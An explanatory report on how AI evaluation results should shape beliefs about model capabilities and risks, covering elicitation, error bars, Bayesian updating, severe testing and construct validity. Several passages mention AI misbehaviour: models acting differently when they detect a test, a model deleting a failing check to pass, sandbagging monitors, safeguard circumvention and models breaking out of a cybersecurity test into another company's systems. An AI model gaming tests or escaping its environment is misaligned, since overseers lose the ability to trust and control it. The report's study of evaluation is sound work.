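# How AI evaluation results change developers' and users' understanding of a model's capabilities and risks

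## What do AI evaluations report, and who relies on them?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an artificial-intelligence model. Testers give the model tasks, record what it does and score the record by a rule they chose beforehand. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train these models on data instead of programming each behaviour, so even the developers learn much of what a model can do by trying it. People who never saw the tests also use the results, including officials who want to know whether a model could help an attacker and companies deciding which model to buy. What they can reasonably conclude depends on what the testers measured and how much of that information reached them.

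### A score of 62

Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 small programs to repair, each with a bug in it. The model passes a task if the repaired program passes the tests that come with it, and it passes 62 of the 100 tasks.

The 100 tasks and the pass rule make up a benchmark, a fixed set that other people can run on other models to compare them. The evaluation also includes the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, uses "evaluation" in this broader sense, for the complete process of measurement, including how testers report the result. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" only for a single set of tasks and calls the whole exercise a "testing run".

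A language model only produces text. To do something like edit a file, it needs software called a harness, which supplies tools, memory and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes this harness from the one that runs and grades the test, and points out that anyone who tests an "agent" is testing the model and harness together. The harness can make a large difference to the results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, describes improving one leading model's harness without changing the model. The success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

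AISI was doing elicitation there, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance by rewording instructions, allowing more reasoning time or adding tools. With a clumsy first prompt, the invented model might have passed only 45 tasks. Too much tuning on the same tasks inflates the score, so the international guide recommends using roughly 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and reserving the rest for the reported score. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the published score would then be based on 20 to 30 of them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe model capabilities, cites work by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests models) in which elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than changing from one model version to another. On this view, a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about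 a testing configuration".

The number of attempts matters too, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the invented model has the same 62% chance on every task, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.38³, about 95%, and its pass^3 is 0.62³, about 24%. If it instead always solves the same 62 tasks and never the other 38, both figures are 62%. The difference would matter a good deal to a buyer, who couldn't distinguish the two models from the 62% score alone.

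The developer publishes the score of 62 in a system card, a document that reports a model's test results and the developer's interpretation of them. The developer may also have announced a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it will change its safeguards. If it had promised tighter security at 70 passes, a score of 62 would not trigger that change. Real thresholds are less precise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, and its examples of thresholds include the potential to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Someone therefore has to judge whether a score shows that potential.

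### Ability, tendency and safeguards

The invented test measures capability, meaning what a model can do under suitable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy: a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Evaluators usually report results as success rates, often alongside a human baseline. For example, AISI found that the best models of late 2025 completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

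Some evaluations measure a model's propensity, which is what it tends to do when several courses of action are open to it, rather than what it could do if it tried. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a model that can write malicious code on request but never does so unasked. A coding test would reveal the ability but not that the model never uses it unasked. Propensity results typically report how often a behaviour occurred, or that a search for it found nothing. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for written reasoning about deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). It found none, though it acknowledged that the monitor might miss some forms. Ordinary scores also reflect both ability and tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports new tests of four propensities, including risk aversion, and better predictions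 of task success when these are used alongside capabilities.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past the protections a developer has added, such as trained refusals and output filters, and the result is often expressed as the amount of effort required. AISI's experts defeated the protections of every system they tested, but getting past those against requests for help with biological misuse took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry document, testers generally look for a model's maximum capability before safeguards are added and test the safeguards afterwards. Counting refusals as failures in a capability test confuses the two and makes a well-guarded model look incapable.

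Some tests measure what people can do with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of what access to the model changes in the world. "Uplift" studies are the second kind, and compare participants who have the model with participants who have only, say, a web search. In AISI's study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this result with a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work with mid-2025 models, and the models had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage procedure. The two findings are compatible, since someone can write a feasible protocol without being able to carry it out, but a reader who saw only one finding would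 get a quite different idea of the danger depending on which one it was.

### From behaviour to decision

Several inferences lie between the invented model's repairs and anything a reader does about them.

1. The model does something on each task. It may behave differently in a test than elsewhere, and AISI did find a few transcripts in which models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.
2. A grader turns the behaviour into a score, 62 out of 100. The grader can fail sound work or pass a cheat, such as a "repair" that deletes the check it was meant to satisfy.
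3. Someone draws a claim from the score, perhaps that the model can repair software. The claim can reach further than the tasks do, which is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure.
4. A reader forms a belief. Without the harness, the settings and the number of attempts, the reader may take a result about one set-up for a fact about the model in general.
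5. The reader decides something. Even a true belief may bear on the wrong question, as when a bank that needs the same repair to work every time relies on an average of single attempts.

Guidance on these steps is uneven. The international guide explains in detail how to run and score tests, but explicitly excludes interpreting the results. Yet the later steps are where readers of the same score disagree. CSIS argues that how dangerous a capability is depends on who has access to it and what they already have. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't give a novice centrifuges, but a state with engineers and facilities might find technical help useful. By that argument, no benchmark score can establish how dangerous a model is, however carefully testers produce it.

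### Who sees which evidence

The developer's own teams see the most because they have earlier versions of the model, can rerun any evaluation, and hold the transcripts, which are complete records of each attempt, including tool calls and written reasoning. However, they may not read them all. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed and odd runs, but acknowledges that automated scanners have to do part of the review when there are many transcripts.

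Outside testers such as AISI and METR see only what the developer allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets testers send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds all of them, along with the ability to retrain the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, logs and company documents. Most outside testers have had black-box access and little time. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models and studies AI governance, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI says it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, partly because it often cannot retrain the models it tests.

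Timing also limits what evaluations can catch. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in the argument, since it is working to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing can be judged separately from that interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the governance research group GovAI, also recommends continuous assessment from inside the company, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

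Some developers have since given outside evaluators more access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from October 2026, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with a lower tier of access, needs approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

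Companies that buy access to a model mostly rely on its system card and on public rankings of models by score. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. The public results available to them are often hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so buyers usually had no second figure to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 of 181 groups of results differed by more than the paper's 5% cut-off. That sample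 is small, and some of the disagreement may be noise because the cut-off doesn't account for ordinary variation between runs. Companies can also test a model on their own work, and Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start.

Individual users learn about a model from their own conversations with it and perhaps from a headline. Someone who asks a model thirty questions in a month has run thirty trials, without a fixed scoring rule or any knowledge of other people's results. Users also don't always get the system that testers measured, because AISI sometimes receives versions with different safeguards from the public one. A user who reports a refusal and a tester who reports an answer can therefore both be right. Users' evidence also reaches the people building on a model. Anthropic describes teams with no tests of their own who learn that an agent has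 got worse only when users complain, and advises turning such complaints into test tasks.

### New facts and reclassified ones

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model builds a better harness, reruns the 100 tasks and gets 71 passes. That result shows something new about what the model can do. Now suppose that, without rerunning the tasks, an engineer reads the 38 failed transcripts and finds that in five tasks the instructions never named the file where the grader looked for the repair. The engineer drops those tasks, and the score rises from 62 out of 100 to 62 out of 95, about 65%. This is a reclassification, meaning that old results now count as test errors instead of limits of ability. Anthropic reports the same kind of flaw from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, and adds that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts,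 the cause is more often a broken task than a lack of ability.

It can also make a model look worse. If the engineer then reviews the 62 passes and finds four in which the model deleted the failing check, those four no longer count as repairs. They may now be evidence about the model's propensities, and they could trouble a reader more than if the model had failed those tasks without deleting the check.

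Reclassifying a result takes judgement, and people can disagree about it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a simulated airline-booking task, and so failed the test as written. Anthropic argues that the model had found a better solution for the customer and that the test was too narrow to allow for it. An airline might read the same transcript and conclude that the agent got round its rules. A buyer who has only the score cannot judge between these interpretations, because doing so requires the transcript.

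## How far should one result change a belief?

How far a test result should change a reader's belief depends on what they believed beforehand and on how likely the same result would have been if that belief were wrong. Bayes' rule, a probability theorem that goes back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes, combines the two. Bayesians, who treat the rule as the standard for changing one's mind, express a belief as a degree of confidence between 0 and 100%. They call the confidence before the result the prior and the confidence after it the posterior.

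### A 5% suspicion

Suppose a developer worries that a new model has a harmful tendency, such as deleting failing checks instead of repairing the code, and puts the chance at 5%. The developer's test detects the tendency in 70% of models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of models that don't. It helps to imagine 2,000 such models.

1. At 5%, 100 of them have the tendency and 1,900 don't.
2. The test flags 70 of the 100 and, by mistake, 95 of the 1,900.
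3. If the new model fails the test, it belongs with those 165, of which 70 have the tendency. The probability is now 70/165, about 42%.
4. If it passes, it belongs with the other 1,835, of which 30 have the tendency. The probability is now 30/1,835, about 1.6%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a way to update beliefs called conditionalization. The reader discards every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 100%, keeping their ratios the same.

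The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a failed test, that is 0.70/0.05, or 14. The odds before the test were 1 to 19, so a failure makes them 14 to 19, or a 14 in 33 (42%) chance. For a clean test, the ratio is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, which makes the odds 0.32 to 19, or a 1.6% chance. Even though a harmful model is 14 times as likely to fail, a model that fails is still more likely to be harmless, because harmless models were so much more common to begin with. This effect is even larger when a monitor scans millions of ordinary conversations.

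The false-alarm rate strongly affects how much a failure should raise the probability. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models instead of 5%, a failure would raise the probability to 79%. If it flagged 20% of them, a failure would raise it to only 16%. The catch rate matters more for a clean result. A reader who suspects that the model detects tests and behaves better in them might put the catch rate at 20%, in which case a clean result lowers the probability only from 5% to about 4.2%.

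Readers who agree on both rates can still move by very different amounts:

| Belief before the test | After a failed test | After a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.6% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 42% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 93% | 24% |
| 90% | 99% | 74% |

A failure raises the estimate of the reader who started at 5% by 37 percentage points and that of the reader who started at 90% by only 9, but both have multiplied their odds by 14. Neither has misread the evidence, and any disagreement that remains comes from their different starting estimates.

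### Error bars on a score of 62

Capability scores need a different calculation because they fall on a scale. A score of 62 out of 100 would have come out a little differently with another set of tasks or on another run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from draw to draw. For tasks scored pass or fail, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For 62 passes in 100 tasks, that is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, in this case from roughly 52 to 72. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true pass rate.

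Suppose a rival model scores 68. Its standard error is about 4.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between the models is √(4.9² + 4.7²), or about 6.8. The rival leads by 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 points worse to 19 points better. In Bayesian terms this is weak evidence, because an observed 6-point lead is only about one and a half times as probable if the rival really is 6 points better as it is if the models are equal.

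That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks. If both models attempted the same 100 tasks, they shared some of the luck, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and calculating the error from those differences. Suppose the rival passed all 62 tasks that the first model passed, plus 6 more. The interval for its lead shrinks to roughly 1 to 11 points. If each model were equally likely to win any task on which they differed, one of them would win all six only about 3% of the time. If the rival instead passed 10 tasks that the first model failed, but failed 4 that the first model passed, its lead would still be 6 points, but the interval would run from about −1 to 13. A reader who has only the two totals can't tell these cases apart, which is a good reason for developers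 to publish results task by task.

Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how confidence intervals can overturn a ranking. On three real benchmarks, Dreadnought wins two, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. Dreadnought looks better at first glance, but Galleon's win is the only one whose interval excludes zero, partly because that benchmark has 5,000 questions and one of the others has just 164.

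Detecting a small difference between two models takes a large test. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. Asking each question several times helps up to a point. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition can't remove the chance variation that comes from which questions the testers chose. Error bars also don't account for a faulty grader or a set of tasks that doesn't represent the skill being tested.

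### No failures in 100 runs

The standard-error formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures. After 100 runs without a failure, it gives an error of zero, as if the testers had proved that the model never fails. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. They use the rule of three, which puts the upper end of the 95% interval at about 3/n when no events occur in n independent observations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

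A model that completes 100 runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.95%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on early clinical trials, presents a formula for choosing the confidence level in this way.

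The 3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But rare failures can matter a great deal in a widely used product. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs would show no failures in 99% of 100-run tests, and ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The ceiling also applies only to the conditions that the testers tried. If the model had internet access in 40 of the 100 runs, the ceiling for runs with internet access is 3/40, or 7.5%. And the calculation assumes that the testers would have noticed any failure. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a grader catches only 70% of a model's failures, the ceiling after 100 apparently clean runs is about 4.2%.

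### Twenty versions of one scenario

Both the error bars and the rule of three assume independent runs. Testers often produce many runs by changing the names, wording or language in a few scenarios. If the model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well, so each extra version adds less evidence than a new scenario would.

Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44, but a formula that allows for related questions gave 1.34, about three times as much. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the corrected standard error was nearly twice the usual one. For a third benchmark, RACE-H, the correction raised the standard error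 by only 10%, so the amount of overlap has to be estimated from each benchmark's data.

The difference can be large for a safety test. Suppose the 100 clean runs were 20 rewordings of each of five scenarios, and the model always responds the same way to rewordings of the same scenario. The testers then have only five independent observations. The rule of three is too rough for so few, but the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate instead of 3%.

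If the model from the 5% example fails a second, independent test with the same error rates, the developer can multiply the odds by 14 again, and the probability rises from 42% to 91%. But if the second test only rewords the first, a grader flaw that caused a false alarm in the first will probably cause another. If the first failure guaranteed the second, the second has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should stay at 42%.

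### Severe tests

Error bars come from a tradition in which statisticians study how often a method goes wrong and usually avoid assigning probabilities to claims. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) bases an account of evidence on that tradition. She argues that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the claim were false. She calls that probability the severity with which the claim has passed.

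Severity depends on the exact claim. If the invented model's true pass rate were only 50%, it would score 62 or less about 99% of the time, so its score is good evidence that the rate is above 50%. That probability falls to about two-thirds if the true rate is 60%, and to less than a third if it is 65%, so the score is weaker evidence that the rate is above those values. Mayo (2004) applies the same reasoning to clean results, which indicate that an error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected it. By that standard, 100 clean runs are almost no evidence against a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

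Severity and Bayesian probability can rank claims in opposite orders, with the higher probability going to the claim that the test has probed less well. In the 5% example, a model without the tendency would have passed 95% of the time, so after a failed test the claim that the tendency is present has a severity of 0.95 but a Bayesian probability of 42%. After a clean test, the claim that the tendency is absent has a severity of only 0.70, because the test misses 30% of harmful models, but its Bayesian probability is 98.4%.

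Most of that 98.4% was there before the test, since the developer started out 95% sure that the model was harmless. If the 95% came from a long record of similar models, ignoring it would be a mistake, and Mayo does accept prior probabilities in special cases where the quantity has a real frequency of its own. But if it was a hunch, a developer who reports 98.4% confidence "after testing" is mostly reporting the hunch. Readers need the prior to decide what to believe about this model, but they should use the test's error rates to judge how much the test contributed.

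Mayo's main complaint about Bayesian tests concerns selective searching. Suppose a tester runs 20 independent checks on a harmless model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance that at least one raises an alarm is 64%. If the tester reports only that alarm, a reader who applies the ratio of 14 will be badly misled. Mayo would say that the alarm is poor evidence because the procedure had little chance of clearing a harmless model. A Bayesian can reach a similar verdict by calculating the probability that at least one of the 20 checks would raise an alarm, but both approaches require knowing how many checks the tester ran.

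Mayo and many Bayesians disagree more deeply about whether a tester's reason for stopping matters. Suppose testers keep adding tasks until one model's lead is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If they continue for long enough, they are certain to find such a lead, even between two equal models. Mayo concludes that the stopping rule changes how much evidence the lead provides. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the data's evidence about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those data. They therefore consider the tester's reason for stopping irrelevant once they have the full results.

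Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that Bayesians can make room for severe tests. They call a test severe when the hypotheses make specific, risky predictions, so that testers can expect the result to shift the odds a long way. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts three days of rain next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. The second theory gains more support if it is right. They also object that Mayo's measure of severity ignores how specific a hypothesis is. Mayo replies that riskiness depends on the test as well as the hypothesis, and that their version of severity helps to plan a test but plays no part in judging the evidence afterwards. Her reply seems right, if limited, since van Dongen and colleagues accept that the Bayesian assessment of the data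 stays the same however severe the test was. Her own measure also has a technical weakness, as *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that it doesn't converge as data accumulate unless the threshold for a severe pass changes with the sample size.

### Are priors arbitrary?

The developer's 5% prior might seem arbitrary. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior consistent with the rules of probability. Critics object that this permits almost any prior, including ones that would prevent people from ever learning from experience.

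One reply is that shared evidence brings people's beliefs closer together. In the example, three independent failures would take the reader who began at 50% to almost 100%, and the reader who began at 0.5% to 93%. Bayesians have proved general theorems of this kind. According to *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (2022), they show that people reach agreement in the long run if their priors are similar enough and they receive the same stream of evidence. Someone who begins at exactly zero never changes their belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the long run may be too long, a serious worry for a developer with a few weeks of testing before a release.

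Objective Bayesians want stricter rules, such as giving equal confidence to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. But the result of applying this rule can depend on how people divide up the possibilities. The encyclopedia gives the example of a square with sides between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Spreading confidence evenly over the lengths gives a one-in-three chance that the side is under 2 centimetres, but spreading it evenly over the areas gives a one-in-five chance. Defenders of the rule answer that at least one of those judgements of ignorance must be mistaken, but that doesn't explain how to tell which.

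Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, suggests working backwards, by first deciding what one ought to believe after various possible results and then choosing priors that lead to those beliefs. For example, suppose a developer thinks that one failure should be enough to halt a release, and that halting requires at least 50% confidence. With this test, the developer would need a prior of at least 1 in 15. The developer may find the decision about halting easier to defend than the prior.

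Testers can avoid part of the dispute by publishing the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own priors. Mayo quotes statisticians who count this among the attractions of Bayesian testing. But to calculate the ratio, testers must know how often their test detects the tendency and how often it gives a false positive, and they can measure those rates only on models whose tendencies they already know.

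### Explanations nobody considered

The likelihood ratio also depends on which explanations people compare, and the better of two explanations can still be a poor one. Van Dongen and colleagues give the example of someone who sees one white swan while testing the claim that 90% of swans are white. If the only alternative is that all swans are black, the white swan rules it out and leaves only the claim. Mayo objects that the observation does almost nothing to rule out other ways the claim could be false, such as 30% of swans being white.

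In the 5% example, the developer considered two explanations for a failure, the harmful tendency and the usual kind of false alarm, and put the odds at 14 to 19. Suppose an engineer then points out that the instructions could be read as permission to delete the check. The probability of the harmful tendency should fall, even though nobody has run a new test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Bayesian method for such cases, which adds the new explanation and keeps the ratio between the old ones. If the developer gives the new explanation a weight of 10 on the same scale, the odds become 14 to 19 to 10, and the probability of the harmful tendency drops from 42% to 33%.

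On this view, every probability is conditional on the explanations considered so far. Critics object that decisions need an unconditional probability. Others reply that people always rely on simplifying assumptions when making decisions. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2022) shows that an earlier version of the method loses the usual guarantee that confidence will eventually settle on the true hypothesis, and proposes a version that keeps a form of it.

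Severe testing has the same problem. Mayo requires a test to probe all the ways a claim could be false, but she can calculate severity only within a statistical model, whose assumptions she says need separate checks. A developer can learn little about an ambiguous task from a 5% false-alarm rate measured on clearly written ones. To find out whether the instructions were ambiguous, someone has to read them along with the transcript of the failed run.

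## When does a score support a claim about a capability?

Error bars and likelihood ratios help a reader judge how precisely a test measured something, but not what it measured. Suppose a developer gives a model several hundred legal questions, supplies the statutes and cases needed to answer each one, and compares the model's answers with a lawyer's. The model gets 90% right, with a narrow confidence interval, and the developer announces that the model is good at legal research. A lawyer doing research has to find the relevant law, check that it is current, and separate the cases that bind the court from those that merely resemble the client's. The model did none of this in the test. It may well be able to, but the score doesn't show whether it can, and adding 10,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't change that.

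### Measuring something nobody can observe directly

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a person's anxiety or intelligence directly and compare it with a test score. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate such tests, which they called construct validation. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes them as saying that it applies whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that isn't "operationally defined". The share of test questions a model answered correctly is operationally defined, because the test procedure is the definition, but "legal reasoning" has no such definition.

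Cronbach and Meehl proposed placing the attribute in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between the attribute, other attributes and observations. Researchers then check whether the scores match these predictions. If the legal benchmark measures legal reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of legal reasoning (convergent validity). Its scores should correlate more strongly with those tests than with tests of something else, such as recall of case names (discriminant validity).

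A test can leave out part of the capability it is meant to measure, as the legal benchmark does with searching. It can also measure something irrelevant. If the model has to answer in a rigid format, the score partly reflects how well it follows formats, and if the questions come from famous cases, the score partly reflects memory. Irrelevant influences are hard to spot because some raise scores and others lower them.

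Many benchmark papers do little to check whether their scores support claims about a capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. They came from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and were published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed 46,114 articles to 522, and 29 specialists read those to select the final 445. The specialists recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its authors chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed.

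Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were easy to obtain, which can distort a score. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's result on it doesn't predict how the model handles large numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers were generous and counted an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users wanted.

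Branford and Kraft go further than the review supports when they conclude from it that many benchmarks are "largely useless". Bean and colleagues recorded what authors reported, and a benchmark can measure the right thing even if its authors never show that it does. The recording also took judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the review shows that readers of a typical benchmark paper will have to work out for themselves much of the case that the benchmark is valid.

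### One score, several inferences

Psychologists have also disagreed about what can be valid. Some hold that a test itself can be, for instance if differences in the attribute it is meant to measure cause differences in the scores. Michael Kane, whose 2013 account is now widely used in educational testing, held that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score. On his view, a score on the legal benchmark might support the claim that the model would answer similar questions well, but not the claim that a law firm should buy the model.

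Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's view to machine learning. They write the general form as M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that the measurements of a set of models, together with some assumptions, imply the inference. They ask researchers to state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They also break the usual inferences into steps with conditions of their own. For the legal model, four of the steps would look like this:

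| Step | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would get about 90% of new questions of this kind right | The test questions didn't influence the model; they are independent draws from one pool; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other legal benchmarks | Performance holds up across related tasks and sources; results under one scoring rule are informative about results under others |
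| Conceptualisation | It is good at legal research | The questions capture the essentials of research; they represent the relevant kinds of case; the scoring reflects good research |
| Decision | The firm should use it | The firm's decision rule reflects its costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

The error bars and the rule of three apply to the generalisation step. A developer could meet every condition there and still fail at conceptualisation, because the benchmark's questions include the relevant law. Kane compares such an argument to a bridge, which a single failing span can make useless. Adding more questions to the legal benchmark strengthens the generalisation step, which is already sound, and leaves the problem with conceptualisation unresolved.

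The scoring rule can also make a score misleading. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories and may offer five guesses for each. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model gets full marks if it guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but none if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects from the street behind the dog. A legal benchmark that gave credit for any memo citing five cases, including the right one, would have the same weakness, since the other four could be nonsense.

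ImageNet has also given researchers unusually good evidence about extrapolation. When a team rebuilt it with the original method and new photographs, models did about 11 to 14% worse but ranked in the same order. Other image benchmarks have shown a similar pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how good any of them is. If the legal benchmark works the same way, a firm could use it to draw up a shortlist but couldn't work out from the 90% how many errors to expect.

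But stable rankings on one benchmark don't guarantee stable rankings on another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a study that gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people, then observed the models' behaviour on matched practical tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the questionnaires tended to rank lower on the tasks.

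### What it means for a model to be able to do something

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried", and people can use this definition without assuming the model has intentions. If the legal model declines a question because it has learned not to give legal advice, it hasn't tried, so the refusal isn't evidence that it can't answer. One excellent memo is also only weak evidence that the model can write good memos, because success has to be reliable.

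Under this definition, the developer also has to specify which system is supposed to have the capability. A model can't really try to find current law unless it is connected to a legal database. The 90% is evidence about how well the unconnected model answers questions from supplied text, but the firm would be buying a different system. The definition doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as reliable, or over what range of requests. Testers also can't always distinguish a model that failed from one that didn't try.

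Linguists and psychologists make a related distinction between competence, what someone knows or is able to do, and performance, what they actually do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may produce ungrammatical sentences. In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that a machine may fail a test because of a superficial constraint rather than a lack of underlying ability. For example, a legal model might identify the right case every time but lose marks for abbreviating its name. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, and they recommend testing the ability to follow the format separately and allowing retries.

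The distinction is easy to abuse because someone who wants to believe in a model can blame every failure on performance. That explanation is useful only if it includes a specific constraint that testers can remove. If the abbreviation caused the failure, the score should rise once the grader accepts abbreviations.

A task may be possible even if every model does badly at it. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When other researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong network of support outside her immediate family. The low scores may therefore reflect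 missing information rather than outcomes that are inherently unpredictable. Similarly, if every model failed a legal question, the cause could be a case missing from the database.

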